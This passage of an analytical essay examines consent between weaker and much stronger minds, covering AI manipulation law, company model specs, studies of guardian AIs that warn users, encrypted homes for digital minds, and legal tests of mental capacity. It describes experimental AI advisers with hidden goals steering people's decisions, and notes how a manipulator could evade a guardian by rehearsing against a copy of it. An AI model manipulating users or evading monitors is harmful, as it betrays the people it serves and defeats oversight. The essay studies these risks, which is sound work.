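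Some groups have made their refusal of contact fairly clear by shooting arrows at visitors or blocking paths with crossed spears. In 2015 the anthropologists Robert Walker and Kim Hill argued in the journal *Science* that governments should not rely on such refusals. They doubted that people would choose isolation if they knew that contact no longer meant massacre or slavery. They also doubted that small, isolated groups could survive in the long run, because outsiders keep getting in. In their view, leaving these groups alone leads to accidental contacts, which are far deadlier than planned contact with doctors who stay long afterwards.

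Survival International, which campaigns for tribal peoples, and indigenous organisations opposed Walker and Hill's case for planned contact. They replied that isolated groups do well where governments protect their land, that contacts planned by experienced officials have also killed many people, and that outsiders have no right to make the decision. The disagreement about whether these groups can survive without contact is partly factual. Walker and Hill's case is strongest where the state is too weak or corrupt to keep loggers out, because some contact is then likely anyway.

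Walker and Hill's argument about consent is less convincing. Consent requires some understanding, but people can usually refuse something without showing that they are well informed. A patient's refusal of an operation still counts if the reason is a bad experience thirty years ago. Walker and Hill's claim about what isolated people would want if they knew more may be true, but officials could test it only by making contact, which they couldn't undo.

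The policy has a serious drawback, since it keeps medicine from people who might want it if they knew it existed. It also can't stop a group from initiating contact. In 2014, some isolated people approached a village on the Envira River in Brazil and caught influenza. A government medical team treated them.

### Rules for AI systems

The European Union's AI Act takes almost the opposite approach, because its bans on manipulation concern particular techniques and their effects. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also bans AI systems that distort people's behaviour in harmful ways by exploiting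 vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Regulators don't have to prove that the company intended to manipulate anyone, since the effect is enough. But they do have to prove the other elements, which would be difficult in Edith's case. The adviser told her the truth, and she is contented, so she doesn't look significantly harmed. Regulators could more easily show that she would otherwise have refused if the adviser had kept a record of the versions of the conversation it tried on its model of her.

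Remorse isn't on the list of vulnerabilities either. DiPaola and Calo criticise laws that treat vulnerability as a status only some groups have, because everyone is vulnerable at times. They imagine a man who starts drinking after a trauma and becomes attached to a chatbot. He is easy to exploit, but he doesn't belong to any group the law protects.

Lawmakers have been most willing to protect children. California has regulated companion chatbots, which are designed to meet users' social needs, since January 2026. When operators know that a user is a minor, they must tell the user that the chatbot is an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or encouraging sexual conduct. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in October 2025 because he thought it might unintentionally ban minors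 from using such products altogether.

Rules meant to protect one group can hurt another. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered Replika, a companion app, to stop collecting Italian users' data, out of concern for minors. DiPaola and Calo report that the company, apparently in response, stopped the chatbot from having erotic conversations with anyone. Some adults had formed romantic attachments to the chatbot and were so distressed that the company posted suicide prevention information. It later restored the feature for existing users who had come to rely on it.

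AI developers have also written broader rules for their own models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, prohibits using them for targeted or large-scale manipulation. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published in October 2026, reorganises this guidance around five values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), human agency here means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the company's red lines unchanged.

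In a passage of the new version that applies directly to Edith's case, OpenAI asks its models to consider how people might respond to more information or more time to think, and to help them reflect. But a model must not treat its prediction of what someone might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". This rules out replacing a person's consent with a psychological model of that person. The passage doesn't fully solve the babysitter's problem, because an AI that helps Edith reflect has to choose which considerations to mention, and her conclusion may depend on that choice. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what the model should do in difficult cases.

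In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, under which Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, good arguments, and appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant. Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases, and should take it as a warning sign if it wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it was influencing them. Edith's adviser would probably fail this test. Unlike the EU's ban, the test doesn't require proof of harm. But Claude applies the test to itself, and people outside Anthropic have little way of checking whether it does so honestly.

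### Why so many rules concern the relationship

DiPaola and Calo suggest that the law scholar Samuel Bray's idea of "power rules" could help protect vulnerable users. Power rules prevent harm by changing how much power people have over one another, rather than by forbidding the harmful act itself. Most of the older rules in this section work similarly, by limiting what the stronger party can do with its position, because manipulation is hard to prove case by case.

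A made-up example shows when a blanket ban makes sense. Suppose that 20 of every 100 relationships between therapists and their patients would be exploitative and do 10 units of harm each, while the other 80 would do 1 unit of good each. Allowing all of them causes 200 units of harm, while banning all of them loses 80 units of good. Now suppose that a committee investigates each relationship, catches half of the exploitative ones and wrongly blocks a tenth of the good ones. This leaves 100 units of harm and loses 8 units of good, for a total loss of 108, which is worse than the ban. To do better than the ban, the committee would have to catch more than 64% of the exploitative relationships, which is less likely when therapists are good at making exploitation look like love.

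If the harms and benefits stay the same but only 5 in every 100 cases are exploitative, a ban would prevent 50 units of harm but lose 95 units of good. This is roughly why the House of Lords didn't ban wives' guarantees. The judges presumed that only a small minority of husbands were abusing their influence.

A ban also changes the stronger party's incentives. A therapist who knows that a relationship with a patient would end his career gains little by using their sessions to encourage her to fall in love with him. The judge in the prosecutor example benefited in the same way from announcing a stricter standard in advance.

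The main objection to these rules is that they override valid consent. A woman who finished therapy twenty months ago may know her own mind, and it seems condescending to tell her that she can't have a relationship with her former therapist. Defenders can reply that the ban restricts and punishes only the therapist, that she can wait or find someone else, and that an exception for sincere couples would require the investigation the ban is meant to avoid. I think this answer is adequate in her case, because the ban rules out one possible partner out of many.

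The answer is much weaker when only the stronger party can provide the benefit. An isolated group can't get antibiotics from a less powerful source. If Edith could get the treatment from a clinic that knew nothing about her, a rule against advisers offering permanent treatments to people who confide in them would do her very little harm. If only the adviser could provide it, the same rule would prevent her from getting it, even if she had wanted it for years before meeting the adviser.

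## Proposals for shielding weaker minds from much stronger ones

Most of the rules in the last section depend on a judge, regulator or professional body that can keep up with the stronger party. These rules would be much harder to enforce against a mind that could outthink every judge as easily as it outthinks Edith. Writers on future minds have therefore looked for protections that don't rely on catching the stronger party afterwards.

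### Narrow channels and delayed release

Bostrom and Shulman suggest limiting people's exposure to AIs with extreme powers of persuasion. People might have to use a special interface to deal with such an AI, or with any environment it had significantly altered, because a program can steer people just by arranging their rewards, as Dezfouli and colleagues showed. Bostrom and Shulman don't say what the interface would look like. One version would let Edith's adviser send a short text once a day, answering questions she had asked. She could still learn facts about the treatment, but the adviser couldn't choose which evening to approach her, use a soothing voice or overwhelm her with arguments. Some evidence supports limits on length and speed, which removed the AI's lead over coached debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' trials.

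Limiting how much the stronger party can say does little good if it still chooses what to say. In the earlier example of tired and worried people, the adviser needed only two short descriptions of the treatment. An interface that gave everyone the same description would stop the adviser from matching descriptions to people, but also from telling Edith something important that applied only to her. The adviser could also get around the interface by persuading someone else, such as Edith's sister, to raise the subject.

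Bostrom and Shulman also suggest holding back extreme persuasive abilities until finer defences are ready. VUB, a university in Brussels, describes a related idea from its professor Vincent Ginis. He bases it on Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to an AI with strong hacking abilities so that they could secure their software. A version for the human mind could include a shared registry of manipulation techniques, and tests of a model's flattery and persuasive power before developers release it widely. Ginis sees two obstacles. People often don't realise they have been manipulated, even in hindsight, and nobody pays to protect human attention the way owners pay to protect software.

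Persuasive ability would also be hard to hold back on its own, because much of it comes from general abilities such as supplying many facts quickly. A delay would therefore keep useful models from people too, and it would last only as long as every capable developer observed it. Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024) recommends legislation against bad persuasion, which could bind developers who wouldn't wait voluntarily.

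### Guardians that warn

A guardian AI would help a person judge what a stronger AI says. Researchers have begun to test simple versions. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had 120 people make four decisions each, such as which fund to invest in, with help from an AI. In half the decisions, the AI had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with a high broker's fee. Some participants also had a guardian, a second AI that read the conversation and could warn them privately but couldn't block anything. The AI achieved its hidden goal 65% of the time without the guardian and 30% with it.

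The guardian also made people warier of honest help, which succeeded 8.6 percentage points less often. In a hiring decision, for example, it too often misclassified a discussion of the candidates' trade-offs as steering. The guardian's value depends on how common manipulation is. Suppose a share p of advisers have hidden goals, and a bad decision is as harmful as missing a good one. The guardian then does more good than harm only if 35p is greater than 8.6(1 − p), so p must be above about 20%. If a bad decision is ten times as harmful, as it might be when the result is permanent, the threshold falls to about 2.4%.

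Warnings can protect people from manipulation without making them better at spotting it. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser monitor, an animated dog that barked when it detected a manipulative message. The 150 participants used an AI to plan a trip and research a presentation. People without the monitor followed the AI's manipulative recommendations 72% of the time. People who got warnings they could dismiss followed the recommendations 54% of the time, but were no more likely to identify the manipulation. Briefing people on the tactics beforehand had no clear effect on their choices, which is discouraging for a registry of manipulation techniques, though the groups were small. Making people write a reply to each warning had no clear benefit either.

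### The guardian's regress

The dog changed people's choices without making them more aware of the manipulation. As Poonsiriwong and colleagues acknowledge, this makes it "a second layer of persuasion", which someone with other motives could use to steer people. The problem gets worse as guardians improve, because a guardian that detects subtle manipulation of Edith has to predict how she will react to the adviser's words, and it could use the same predictions to manipulate her. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) imagines "guardian angels" that warn people who are about to do something they could seriously regret, and compares related systems that constrain or manipulate people to fallen angels. If the first guardian needs a second to watch it, the second presumably needs watching too.

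Inspection by AI might help protect weaker minds. Bostrom and Shulman describe an AI inspector for private computers whose source code anyone can check, and which keeps no memory of what it saw after making its report. A guardian built this way couldn't build up a file on the person it protects. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also propose running the monitor on the user's own device, because a company that watched everyone's conversations could learn who was easiest to steer. In their study, people who trusted AI more followed more of the manipulative advice and reported noticing less of it.

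But public code would let the adviser practise on an exact copy of the guardian until it found a message that got through. If the maker kept the code secret, Edith would have to take the maker's word for what the guardian did. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber warns of "truth-washing", in which many groups claim to be developing truthful AI and people can't tell which ones are. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that non-experts could rely on chains of trust, where each person trusts some authority who can check an AI. They add that even experts would find it hard to verify the honesty of an AI capable of sophisticated strategy.

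Another proposal, for an AI that has to serve two parties who distrust each other, is to have the less capable party design it and the more capable one inspect it. That way, the stronger party can't hide anything in the design that the weaker would miss. This works only if the weaker party can build a good enough AI. Edith can't, though a large group of people working together might.

Edith could instead use several guardians from rival makers. Suppose she has three, each with a 10% chance of being corrupt. If these chances are independent, there is a 2.8% chance that at least two are corrupt and form a majority. But if there is also a 5% chance that a shared flaw has corrupted all of them, perhaps because their makers used similar training data, the risk of a corrupt majority stays above 5% however many she adds. She would also have to decide what to do when her guardians disagreed, and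 each of them would have a reason to persuade her.

The regress is less serious if a guardian can be much weaker than the manipulator. Wachowiak and colleagues found some evidence for this in simulated conversations, where other AIs played the people making decisions. The manipulator achieved its hidden goal 34.7% of the time with no guardian, 10.8% with a guardian as capable as itself, and 13.5% with a guardian no more capable than the target. Telling the target to be sceptical also worked fairly well, so part of the benefit may come from ordinary suspicion, which doesn't take much intelligence. These results are encouraging, but the gaps in capability between the models were tiny compared with the gap in Edith's case. Her adviser also says only true things, which would give a weak guardian little to object to.

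A guardian could be narrower still. A program that blocked all talk of permanent treatments for a month after a family quarrel would be too simple to manipulate anyone, but it would miss whatever its designer hadn't foreseen. Edith could also choose her guardian before meeting the adviser, so that the adviser couldn't influence the choice. But a guardian she chose at twenty would need updating by the time she was forty, and each update would give the adviser a chance to influence her.

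None of these answers ends the regress, but they suggest what a reasonably safe guardian would be like. Edith would have chosen it early, independent people would have inspected it, and it could only warn her or make her wait.

### A secure home for a digital mind

A person whose mind ran on a computer would have a more basic problem, because the computer's owner could alter that mind directly. Christiano's secure home, described earlier as a defence against replaying a mind, would take this power away from the owner. The occupant lives in a virtual house and controls everything in it. The occupant chooses which outside messages to accept and in what form, so advice spoken in a warm voice could arrive as plain text. The occupant can also visit other virtual worlds, set limits on what happens there, and return home quickly.

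The design turns the mind and the house into a single program and scrambles it, so that the owner of the computer can run it but can't read or change it. After each step, the program encrypts and seals a record of its state. It checks the seal before the next step and won't continue if anyone has tampered with the record.

Sealing doesn't stop the owner from copying the sealed program or restoring an earlier copy. Christiano therefore adds a small tamper-resistant device that stamps each incoming message with a number and never reuses a number. The program accepts only the message with the next number in the sequence. An attacker who returned the mind to step 500 to try a different message couldn't get a second message stamped 500. A mind that wanted to be copied could authorise this by linking the copy to another device.

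With the cryptography available when Christiano wrote in 2021, the program might run about ten billion times slower than normal, so one second of the occupant's life would take more than 300 years. Christiano thought better methods could eventually reduce the slowdown to a factor of two, but also found ten or ten thousand plausible. At ten thousand, a day of the occupant's life would take 27 years. Christiano expected that most digital people would never have such a home.

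The home also has several weaknesses. The occupant has to trust whoever made the device, and the owner can still switch the program off. An attacker could try trillions of malicious messages in search of a software bug. Christiano also admits that someone might persuade the occupant to hand over their own code. The occupant could give up the ability to read that code, but Christiano thinks enough persuasion would probably get them into trouble anyway. The home would protect the occupant very well against force, but much less well against an adviser they had chosen to listen to. A guardian could read the messages first, but the occupant would have to find one they could trust.

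### Help that works like a law of nature

Locks and guardians are less useful against a powerful mind that means well, like Kumar's babysitter. Yudkowsky argues in *Free to Optimize* that such a mind might do best to improve the rules of the world and otherwise leave people alone. One of his models is the legal principle that courts follow precedent, even though later judges may know more. This makes the law predictable enough for people to plan their lives around it. Gravity is predictable in the same way. People know it has no exceptions, so they learn to use it for their own purposes instead of pleading for special treatment.

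In Yudkowsky's example, an AI predicts that you will earn $999,750 and wants you to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives you $250. The help looks slight, but the AI would have given you the full million if it had predicted that you would do nothing, so your work made no difference to the total. A second AI gives you $1,000,000 whatever you do.

| | If you work | If you do nothing | Difference your work makes |
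|---|---|---|---|
| AI that tops you up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| AI that gives a flat $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 |

The second AI gives you far more but controls your future less. Yudkowsky also considers the objection that if you stopped working after the first AI gave you $250 and left, you would have only that much. This is true, but the AI chose the amount by predicting what you would do. Yudkowsky also worries that people who expect reliable help may stop using their own strength.

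Fixed rules would prevent the tailoring that makes Edith's adviser dangerous. A power that followed such rules might offer the treatment to everyone on the same published terms, and nobody would raise the subject on a bad evening. But it would still have to choose the terms, and it could foresee how many people would accept each version. Yudkowsky's example has the same problem. If the second AI had chosen its flat payment because it wanted you to end up with exactly $1,999,750, it would be controlling your future, and you could not tell.

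Some readers doubted that the rules could be simple enough. They argued that the improvements people want, such as a world without cruelty, are so complicated that applying them might take intelligence, and people might end up living under an alien mind harder to understand than a person. Another reply was that judges also reason in complicated ways, and people can predict them by reasoning similarly. This works much less well for a mind that doesn't think like ours. Yudkowsky thinks even modern law isn't simple enough, because nobody can know all of it.

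### Living beside much greater minds

In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky argues that vastly superior minds can diminish people even without interfering. His main example is the Culture, a society in Iain M. Banks's novels where people live for about four hundred years in great comfort and superintelligent Minds run everything important. The people want to feel useful, and their society justifies its easy life by helping less advanced civilisations, but the Minds could do this work faster and better. Yudkowsky compares the Culture's people to the children in C. S. Lewis's Narnia, who are supposed to be the heroes although the lion Aslan could have won without them.

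Yudkowsky would like existing people to grow gradually into greater minds themselves, with no superintelligences on their "playing field" in the meantime. His alternative is to create human-level minds with different emotions, who wouldn't feel overshadowed. Giving existing people those emotions would be uncomfortably close to Edith's treatment, since it would remove their objection by changing how they feel.

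His argument rests mostly on asking readers whether they would prefer the same life without the Minds. Many probably would, but it is hard to judge how strongly. People still play chess passionately long after computers surpassed them, although it helps that tournaments exclude computers.

An obvious objection to keeping stronger minds at a distance is that people sometimes badly need their help. In Narnia, Aslan's absence leaves the inhabitants under a tyrant through a hundred years of winter, and Yudkowsky calls his leaving "kind of an awful thing to do". One reader argued that the Culture's people need the Minds to protect them from those who seek glory through war. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Carl Shulman discusses many ways credible AI advisers could have helped the world avoid COVID-19. A stronger mind that could have prevented the pandemic but kept its distance for the sake of human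 dignity would bear a lot of responsibility for the harm.

Yudkowsky agrees that people in danger should get help as quickly as possible. He thinks that rescue eventually ends, and that life then needs some other purpose. But new dangers keep appearing, and someone has to decide which ones justify intervention. The case for staying away is much stronger when people want help with their careers or friendships than when they are dying of something curable. Fixed rules could cover many urgent cases, for example by guaranteeing everyone a vaccine, without a superior mind managing anyone's life.

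### The right to leave

People could also have a right to leave any community or relationship that a stronger mind dominates. They would need to know about the alternatives, because the right is of little use to someone who has never heard of anywhere else. This matters most for children, who didn't choose where they were born. If many communities lived under one powerful overseer, each could follow its own way of life, but none would be allowed to hide the others from its children.

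Leaving also requires somewhere to go and the means to survive there. Banks argues in *A few notes on The Culture* that states would have little control over people in space, because ships and habitats have to be largely self-sufficient, whereas on a planet a stronger force can surround an enclave. Bostrom and Shulman are less hopeful about distance, pointing out that a society with access to space resources could quickly outgrow those without it and leave them powerless. Nobody could leave the overseer itself if it stopped people from building a rival, as it might have to for everyone's safety.

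A sufficiently persuasive mind could keep people from leaving without force. It could predict who was becoming restless and talk to them before they left, or describe the alternatives truthfully but in an order that made them sound bleak. The right to leave would still protect Edith to some extent, because she could stop talking to her adviser whenever she liked. It would no longer protect her after the treatment, because leaving the adviser wouldn't undo the change to her temperament.

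### Narrowing the gap

All of these protections would matter less if the difference in power were smaller, so Kumar would reduce the difference itself. *Consent across power differentials* raises a difficulty with this. Before unequal parties can decide things together, they have to agree on how to do so, and they are still unequal when they make that agreement. The stronger party could steer the choice of procedure as easily as any other choice.

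Making the weaker party more capable is the most ambitious approach. Better tools would help Edith. Forethought, for example, proposes AI briefings that would set out the main considerations and uncertainties before a decision. But better tools wouldn't narrow the gap between Edith and her adviser if the adviser's tools improved just as fast. Enhancing her mind might narrow it, but that is itself a self-modification, and she would have to consent to it while the gap was at its widest. Enhancement could also create new gaps between people. As one of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out, among billions of people someone will want to become a superior mind immediately. Everyone else would have to hold that person back to prevent a new gap, and the reader found it odd to restrict one person's intelligence because others weren't ready.

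Weakening the stronger party has the opposite drawback, because a less intelligent adviser would also be worse at medicine. Taking away particular advantages may be enough. Edith's adviser is dangerous to her mainly because it has years of her conversations and can choose when to speak. An equally intelligent adviser that had never met her, and spoke only at appointments she had made, would know as much about the treatment but far less about how to get her to agree to it.

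## What counts as a sound mind

Even with an adviser that had never met her, Edith's consent would count only if she were able to make the decision. Lawyers traditionally called this having a sound mind, and their best-known test of it comes from disputes about wills. A will resembles Edith's treatment in that the person who made it can't correct it once it takes effect.

### A man who believed devils were chasing him

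John Banks was in a lunatic asylum in 1841. More than twenty years later he still believed that devils and a dead man named Featherstone Alexander were pursuing him. He also managed his money carefully. On the day in 1863 when he gave instructions for his will, he worked out a fair rent for some cottages and turned down a cheque because there was no bank nearby. He left his property to his niece, Margaret Goodfellow, who lived with him. After they had both died, the property passed to someone who wasn't related to Banks by blood, and Banks's heir challenged the will.

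Two earlier judgments had treated the mind as indivisible, so that any insane delusion made a person unfit to make a will. The judges of the Queen's Bench, in *Banks v Goodfellow* (1870), disagreed and upheld the will. They reasoned that the law lets people make wills because owners usually divide their property better than a fixed rule would. It should therefore take away that right only from people who can't weigh the things that matter in making a will. Someone making a will must:

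- understand what a will is and what it will do
- understand how much property they are giving away
- be able to appreciate the claims of the people they ought to consider
- have no mental disorder or delusion that distorts their feelings or sense of right and so changes what they decide

Banks met these conditions because his delusions about devils and a dead man had nothing to do with his niece. If he had left a child out of his will while believing that people were persecuting him, the judges would have inferred that his illness had affected the decision.

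On this approach, a person can be of sound mind for one act but not another. The judges quoted an American ruling that someone may be fit to make a will but not a contract, because most people have thought for years about who should get their property, while a contract may raise new questions. This reasoning counts slightly against Edith, who had probably never thought about becoming placid until the adviser mentioned it.

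English judges still use the *Banks v Goodfellow* test for wills. Macfarlanes' *Banks v Goodfellow stands the test of time* reports that the judge in *Clitheroe v Bond* held that newer legislation on mental capacity had not replaced the test. *The Medico-Legal Approach to the Assessment of Testamentary Capacity* (Jakubek, Montag and colleagues, 2025) reviews twelve articles on the test. Several criticise it for concentrating on psychosis, although dementia is now a more common problem, and one criticises it for leaving out the ability to reason from what one knows.

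The judges in Banks's case also relied on *Harwood v Baker*, in which a dying man whose illness had dulled his brain left everything to his second wife. He may well have known he was giving it all to her, but the judges in *Harwood* asked whether he had also been able to remember his other relatives and consider their claims. They thought the law's protection was most necessary when one object could be "so forced upon the attention" of a weakened mind that it shut out all others.

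This is quite close to what the adviser does to Edith, since she is thinking mostly about her temper on the evening after she has shouted at her son. But the test depends on what she is able to consider, and her mind isn't weakened. She would remember the requiem at once if someone mentioned it, so she passes even if nobody does.

### Four abilities

Modern medicine and law usually speak of decision-making capacity instead of a sound mind. *The MacArthur Treatment Competence Study. III* (Grisso and Appelbaum, 1995) measured four abilities that American courts look for in patients. Edith seems to have them all.

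| Ability | Example of a failure | Edith, on the evening the adviser asks |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing a choice | A patient is so torn between two treatments that he can't settle on either | She says yes |
| Understanding | A patient can't say what a drug's risks are, even after a nurse has explained them one at a time | She can describe the treatment accurately |
| Appreciating that the facts apply to oneself | A patient with well-documented hallucinations insists that she isn't ill | She knows she has a temper and that she would be the one to change |
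| Reasoning | A patient picks a treatment without considering what it would do to his daily life | She weighs a calmer home against the loss of grief |

Appreciation is the least obvious of these. A severely depressed woman may understand that a drug helps most people with her illness and still be certain that it can't help her. In Grisso and Appelbaum's study, depressed patients who dismissed treatment most often said they were too sick for anything to work. Patients with schizophrenia who dismissed it most often believed that someone meant it to harm them.

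Edith may not be able to imagine being placid, but that wouldn't count as a failure of appreciation in this study, where patients failed by denying documented symptoms or by rigidly insisting that treatment was useless. A standard that required this kind of imagination would also exclude a lot of ordinary consent, since most people who agree to a first operation can't really imagine the recovery.

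### The presumption of capacity

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires people to assume that an adult has capacity unless it is shown otherwise. They must take all practicable steps to help a person decide before concluding that the person can't, and an unwise decision isn't enough to show incapacity. Legal Action Group's *An overview of the Mental Capacity Act 2005* lists abilities much like those Grisso and Appelbaum describe: understanding the relevant information, retaining it, weighing it and communicating a decision. The test applies to a particular decision at a particular time, so a person may have the capacity to choose meals but not to sell a house.

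The Act protects eccentric people from relatives and doctors who think they know better, but it gives less protection to someone who agrees to a strange proposal. At the trial over Banks's will, the judge told the jury that those defending the will had to prove he was fit to make it. Under the Act, anyone who doubted Edith's capacity would have to prove that she lacked it. They would also have to show that the cause was an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain, and remorse after a family row probably doesn't qualify.

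The duty to help creates a difficulty, because whoever helps also chooses the setting, like Kumar's babysitter. The official notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* suggest putting the person somewhere comfortable, or bringing in an expert to help them express their views. This is sensible advice for a doctor with a frightened patient, but Edith's adviser could also say that it picked a quiet evening at home to make her comfortable.

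### Who has these abilities

Grisso and Appelbaum studied hospital patients in three American cities: 75 with schizophrenia, 92 with major depression and 82 with heart disease. They matched each patient by age, sex, race, education and occupation with a healthy person from the same area. They used three instruments. In the first, people received information about an illness and its treatments, all at once and then one part at a time, and had to repeat it in their own words. In the second, patients were asked whether they accepted that they were ill and that treatment might help. In the third, people had to recommend a treatment to an imaginary patient, explain why, and work through problems about probability and consistency.

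The researchers set the cut-offs for understanding and reasoning so low that fewer than 5% of the healthy people would count as impaired. The shares below the cut-offs were:

| | Schizophrenia | Depression | Heart disease | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 28% | 5% | 7% | 2% |
| Reasoning | 24% | 8% | 0% | 2% |
| Appreciation | 23% | 12% | 2% | not tested |
| At least one of these | 52% | 24% | 12% | 4% |

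The separate figures for heart patients add up to less than 10%, so there must be a small error either in one of them or in the 12% total.

About half of the patients with schizophrenia and three-quarters of those with depression did adequately on every test, which is strong evidence that a diagnosis does not prove incapacity. The true rates of impairment were probably higher, though, because doctors had asked the researchers not to approach some of the most disturbed patients. Many people also understood more when they heard the information in parts, so a poor first answer may be due more to the explanation than to the patient.

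Whether a patient is judged competent also depends on the test. *Comparison of standards for assessing patients' capacities to make treatment decisions* (1995), an analysis of the same groups, found that each measure picked out different patients as impaired, and that passing the hardest standard didn't guarantee passing the others. For example, a patient who falsely believes his doctor is poisoning him could reason well from that belief, and so pass a test of reasoning but fail a test of whether he grasps his own situation.

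Grisso and Appelbaum observe that doctors rarely question a patient's capacity unless the patient refuses the treatment they recommend, and only about 7% of psychiatric inpatients refuse. Since far more than 7% of the patients with schizophrenia had impaired abilities, most impaired patients must be agreeing to treatment without anyone checking their capacity. Edith would be agreeing with the only expert present, so nobody would have a reason to test her capacity.

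### How far assessors agree

Assessors agree well when they follow a structured interview such as *The MacCAT-T*, which covers the same four abilities. *Decision making capacity for treatment in psychiatric inpatients* (Marcó-García, Ariyo and colleagues, 2024) reviewed twenty studies and concluded that reliable assessment is possible and that most psychiatric inpatients can make decisions about their treatment.

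Assessors without a structured method agree much less. In *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent* (Di Fazio, Morena and colleagues, 2024), five specialists interviewed the same 34 outpatients with schizophrenia and scored each of the four abilities. The correlation between two specialists' scores ranged from about zero to 0.65. Some of this disagreement may have arisen because each specialist used scenarios from his or her own field, so an anaesthetist and a psychiatrist may have asked about quite different decisions.

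Busy doctors also miss incapacity more often than they wrongly suspect it. *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment* (Fassassi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2009) compared the judgments of experienced clinicians on a medical ward with those of a senior psychiatrist. Among patients who were conscious and not severely confused, the psychiatrist judged 14 incapable and 143 capable. The clinicians recognised about 8 of the 14 as incapable, and doubted the capacity of about 5 of the 143.

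Even close agreement wouldn't show that assessors are right, since they could share a bias. *Capacity in vacuo* (Spencer, Wilson and colleagues, 2017) audited 72 assessments by a hospital psychiatry service in London and found only two that met its standard for documentation. Patients who didn't agree to the proposed intervention had about 22 times the odds of being found to lack capacity. This may be partly because people who are too ill to decide refuse more often, but we would also expect it if some assessors treated disagreement as a symptom.

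### Should riskier decisions require more ability?

Many people think a patient needs better decision-making ability to refuse a life-saving operation than to choose between two similar antibiotics. In a case about refusing treatment, an English court said, "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required." *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?* (Berens and Kim, 2022) found 41 publications that took a position on this. Twenty-two supported raising the required level of ability with the risk, 12 held that only the required evidence of ability should rise, and 7 rejected both views.

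The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock are the best-known supporters of a sliding scale. They argue that because a finding of capacity decides whether a person's choice will stand, assessors have to balance respect for the choice against the person's welfare. Assessors can mistakenly let an incapable person come to harm or mistakenly overrule a capable one. The first mistake becomes worse compared with the second as the possible harm grows.

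Suppose the probability that a patient can't make a decision is p. Following an incapable patient's choice does harm H, and overruling a capable patient does harm W. Overruling the patient then does less expected harm when pH is greater than (1 − p)W. If the two harms are equal, p must be above 50%, but if H is nine times W, p only has to be above 10%.

But p measures the assessor's doubt, not how much ability the patient needs. The argument from the two mistakes therefore supports asking for stronger evidence when the stakes are high, which the philosopher Mark Wicclair and most other critics of the sliding scale already accept. The sliding scale's supporters and critics disagree about cases where nobody doubts what the patient can do. Suppose everyone agrees that a man understands and reasons at a modest level. On Buchanan and Brock's view, he may be competent to choose an antibiotic but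 not to refuse surgery, while on Wicclair's view, the risk doesn't affect his competence.

Wicclair's main worry is that assessors will use the scale to covertly impose their own opinion of the right choice. If they think a refusal is dangerous, they can set the standard so high that the patient fails. They can then say they never overrule competent patients, but this commits them to little if they call patients incompetent whenever they want to overrule them. The standard can also be too low, so that a badly confused patient counts as competent because he agrees with the doctor.

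*Difficult Capacity Cases* (2022), which includes interviews with hospital psychiatrists, gives an example of the scale in practice. An assessor found that a woman with anorexia and difficulty swallowing lacked the capacity to decide what to eat. A speech therapist then explained that certain foods were less likely to choke her than people had thought, and a psychiatrist found that she had capacity. Her mental abilities may not have changed between the two assessments. Supporters of the scale would say that the decision required less ability because it was less dangerous, while critics would say that the psychiatrist had simply become less worried about her choice.

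The other famous objection is that if refusing an operation is much riskier than having it, a patient could be competent to accept it but not to refuse it. This sounds absurd because the patient is answering the same question with the same mind in both cases. Buchanan and Brock accept this result, and Brock argues that a yes and a no come from different reasoning. I find that unconvincing because the assessor is supposed to find out whether the patient can reason before knowing what the patient will answer.

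Den Hartogh's *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* gives a better reply. Someone who gets a sum right has probably shown that he can do it, while a wrong answer gives some reason to doubt that he can. Likewise, a patient's dangerous refusal of treatment can be a reason to check his capacity when acceptance would not be. But if the check shows that he can't decide, his acceptance wouldn't have been valid consent either.

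The dispute is partly about words. Berens and Kim found that 16 of the 17 publications that let outside circumstances affect competence supported the sliding scale, while none of the 9 that defined it purely by a person's abilities did. Both camps could agree to stop a confused man from leaving hospital. I think the critics' wording is more honest, because an assessor who overrules a capable patient has to admit it.

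In Edith's case, the sliding scale seems to require greater decision-making ability to consent than to refuse, because the treatment is permanent. But the adviser could say that refusing is the riskier choice, since it may mean thirty more years of shouting at people she loves. An assessor who was moved by requiems might think consenting is riskier. *Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference* defends a sliding scale and treats the way we judge risk as central to whether the view is plausible. Here, two reasonable assessors would judge the risk differently because they value different temperaments.

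We can set a higher standard for Edith's acceptance than for her refusal without deciding whether placidity is good for her. The reason is that she can refuse today and still accept next year, but she can't undo an acceptance. The unequal standards are also less troubling here than in a hospital, where doctors who find a patient incompetent to refuse may treat him against his will. Someone who found Edith incompetent to accept would leave her as she is.

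Still, a higher standard wouldn't help her much, because she would probably pass even a very demanding test. She is intelligent and can explain the treatment and give reasons for wanting it.

### What the tests leave out

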